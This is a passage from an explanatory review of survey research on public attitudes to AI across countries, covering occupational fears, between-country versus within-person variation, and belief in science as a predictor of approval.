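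Dong and colleagues propose a different psychological explanation. They asked people which of eight traits, such as warmth and fairness, a good judge or doctor needs, and how far AI could ever have those traits. People were more afraid of AI in jobs where they thought it would fall short of the traits needed. This shortfall explained only 0.4% of the variation in individuals' fear, but 40% of the variation in average fear for each occupation in each country. The second figure fell to 15% after allowing for differences between occupations that are common to most countries, such as the greater fear of AI judges. The theory is also about machines that do a job badly, so it explains little about fears of surveillance or misuse.

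Most of the variation in opinion is between people in the same country. Rice and Wu analysed telephone interviews that Pew conducted with 32,330 people in 20 economies just before the pandemic. The share who thought AI was good for society ranged from 43% to 85% across economies, yet the economy people lived in explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in their answers. If 65% of people approve overall, an effect of that size means that a typical economy lies about 11 to 13 points from the average. Economies can therefore differ widely in their average opinion even though knowing where someone lives does little to predict what they think.

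According to Brauner and colleagues, Sai Wang's 2025 study of 20 countries found that individual differences shape views of AI more than cultural context does, but Flanders and Nungsari describe it as showing that both matter. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a survey of more than 11,000 adults that found similar social divides in eight countries over what generative AI meant for people's jobs.

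The best single predictor of whether people in the World Values Survey called AI good was a general belief that science and technology make the world better. It was among the leading predictors in all 24 countries, though more consistently in some than in others. In the secular group, a typical step up in that belief raised the chance of calling AI good by about 14 points, compared with 8 points in the mixed group. Flanders and Nungsari found no clear link in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco.

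They also tested whether a statistical model built on data from 23 countries could predict opinions in the one left out. Given one person who called AI good and one who called it bad, the model correctly identified which was which about 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. In those same four countries it was right less than 55% of the time, so the patterns found elsewhere hardly capture what leads people there to welcome or fear AI.
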